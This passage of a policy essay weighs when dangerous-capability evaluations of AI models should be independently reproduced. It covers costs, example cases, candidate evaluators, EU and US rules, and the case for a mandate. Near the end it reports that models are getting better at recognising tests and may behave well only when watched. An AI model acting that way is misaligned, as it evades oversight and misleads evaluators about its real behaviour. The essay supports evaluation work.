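If we assume, purely for illustration, that q = 5% and r = 40%, the multiple-choice reproduction pays for itself when a wrong decision would cost more than $335,000. For the cyber range, the threshold is $5.7 million. A mistake about a leaderboard entry would rarely cost that much, but wrongly releasing a model that can carry out serious attacks easily could.

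Four questions help to estimate q and L.

The loss from a wrong score depends on the decision the score informs. If a developer would do the same thing whatever the result, the loss is close to zero. It is much larger when the score determines whether a model gets stronger safeguards, and most of it may then fall on people outside the company.

The choice also depends on how close the score is to a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a fault that moves the score by 3 points matters at 48% but probably doesn't at 15%. However, the largest faults can matter even when the score is far from the threshold, as with the output limit that cut GPT-5.4's SecEval score to almost zero. A very low score from an untested pipeline should therefore count as close to the threshold until somebody has read the transcripts.

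New code raises q. A pipeline that another team has already reproduced is more like the standard command in a clinical trial, and a new model may need only a small comparison. Reuse also lowers the cost per model. If ten models go through the same second pipeline, the $80,000 environment costs $8,000 per model.

Finally, some decisions are hard to reverse. A developer that discovers an error can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, so L is higher.

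Here is how the scheme might apply to five invented cases, all of which assume that the builders have already run their own tests:

| Evaluation | What matters most | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Public science test for a launch announcement | No safety decision depends on it | Publish item-level results and let others check them |
| Hacking test at 46%, with safeguards due at 50%, new code | Close to the threshold | Code audit, then a full second pipeline |
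| The same test at 12%, with a pipeline that another team has reproduced | Far from the threshold, familiar code | Read transcripts and run the second pipeline on a sample |
| Biological weapons test below the threshold, before a release of weights | Irreversible | Code audit and a full second pipeline, however low the score |
| Cyber range that a model solves every time, with the strictest safeguards already on | The decision is unlikely to change | Repair known faults and run it again |

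Zero Energy resembles the last case. At the median costs, running GPT-6.2 Astra ten more times with the router repaired would cost about $1,700 plus the repair, and would show how much the fault had helped the model. Rebuilding the whole range would cost far more and would probably not change how anyone treats the model.

Any scheme like this can fail if its users misjudge the risks. Randall and Coar recommend recording every error, the check that found it, and whether it was found before or after delivery. Evaluators could do the same, and could also reproduce a few randomly chosen evaluations that they had rated as low risk. If those contain serious errors, the ratings are wrong. The records would also supply some of the missing data on how many errors a second pipeline catches.

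### Who could do the work

A separate team inside the developer has the best access. It can use the model without safeguards, start before release and read any log, and the developer doesn't need to keep secrets from it. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government report on AI accountability, found internal evaluations more mature than independent ones at the time, but warned that organisations may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves. The second team would share an employer, software and probably coding agents with the first, and both would know which result management wanted. An internal team is a good choice for finding ordinary bugs early, but outsiders shouldn't give much weight to its agreement with the first team.

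A paid evaluator can bring different people and tools, but it depends on the developer for both access and future contracts. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. That is enough for a thorough reproduction, but as NPR points out, Accenture also has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to other companies.

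Evaluators can have a conflict of interest even if they don't charge. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but that working with their unreleased models and using their products for free "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers have all the bargaining power. An evaluator that insists on enough time for a second pipeline can lose the work to one that doesn't.

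Government institutes depend less on developers' money, and they can test for threats that involve classified knowledge. AISI gives this expertise as one reason for governments to run their own evaluations. AISI also gets access to some models before release. But it has limited staff and competing priorities, and building its early evaluation suites took thousands of hours. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country, or that uses their products, also has reasons to avoid a quarrel with them. AISI and its American counterpart already evaluate some models jointly, including the Chinese model Kimi K3. For a few of these joint projects, each institute could build its own pipeline.

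Academics are usually the freest to publish an embarrassing result, and they may know the subject better than anyone at the developer. But they seldom get access to unreleased models or dangerous test items, and they are also limited by money. HAL spent its $40,000 on only one run per combination of model and harness, which is too few for a precise comparison. Academics are best placed to reproduce public tests on public models, particularly models with downloadable weights, which can't change between the two teams' runs.

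A government institute with enough staff looks like the best candidate to reproduce an evaluation that informs a decision about a dangerous capability, because it can handle the secret material and does not depend on the developer for income. A paid evaluator could also do this if someone other than the developer chose it and set the timetable.

### What developers have to do now

Under the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), model evaluations should be reproducible, meaning that they give consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and conditions. This is closer to a rerun than to an independent reproduction, since the definition doesn't require a second pipeline. A developer can demonstrate reproducibility through successful peer review or reproduction by a third party, by giving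 the EU's AI Office enough of its data, code and documentation, or by using public interfaces and technical standards.

The code's definition of internal validity, meaning accuracy within the test setting, comes a little closer. A developer can show it by, for example, running an evaluation several times in different environments or varying its parts one at a time. A developer could also use a second pipeline as evidence of internal validity, but could satisfy the definition without one.

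Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code's separate rule on outside evaluators. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. To count as independent, they must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. An internal team would clearly fail that test, and an evaluator with a large contract elsewhere in the company might fail it too.

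Signing the code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories who follow it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, which gives developers a strong incentive to sign. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers may show compliance in other ways, which is consistent with NPR's report that no law currently requires third-party evaluation.

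On 29 September 2026, US President Trump met leaders of the major AI companies and presented a document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. The companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. An evaluator could do this by reviewing procedures, without running any tests. The document signalled that there would be no government regulation for now.

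### The case for a mandate

The best argument for compulsory reproduction is that developers don't bear most of the harm their mistakes cause. If a faulty pipeline makes a dangerous model look harmless, the developer can release it sooner and with fewer restrictions, while the public takes most of the risk. Even an honest developer will use too small a value for L in the formula above, and reproduce too few evaluations, if it counts only its own losses. A mandate would also stop developers from reproducing only the results they feel confident about, and would give evaluators a legal right to the time they now have to ask for.

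The expense would be modest because few companies are involved. People who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 developers would face its strictest duties, according to a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. If 15 developers each paid for five reproductions a year at the cost of the cyber range, the annual total would be about $8.6 million.

Supporters of audits and new evaluations can argue that spending the same money on those would improve safety more. The $114,300 for one cyber range would pay for more than 1,100 hours of auditing. An audit can also find faults in the test items themselves, which a second pipeline inherits. Nobody has measured how many errors a second pipeline would find that a good audit would miss.

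New evaluations may be even more urgent. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Researchers told NPR that results often reveal little about behaviour outside the test, and that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, two pipelines will both record good behaviour.

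A broad mandate could also encourage bad reproductions. A company that must produce a matching result by a deadline has an incentive to show the second team the first team's score, which turns double programming into copying. Drug regulators didn't require double programming, but they inspect trials and expect companies to be able to reconstruct their results. Many companies adopted double programming to satisfy inspectors.

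For most evaluations, the case for audits and new tests is stronger than the case for reproduction. It is weaker when a low score would let a developer publish a model's weights or remove a safeguard, because an error may then be impossible to undo, and the developer benefits if nobody finds it. Under a narrow rule for those cases, the developer could commission an audit first, and a regulator would then choose one of the evaluations behind the decision for a second team to reproduce. If the regulator announced its choice only after the developer had frozen its specification and recorded its scores, the developer would have to prepare every evaluation as if it might be chosen.
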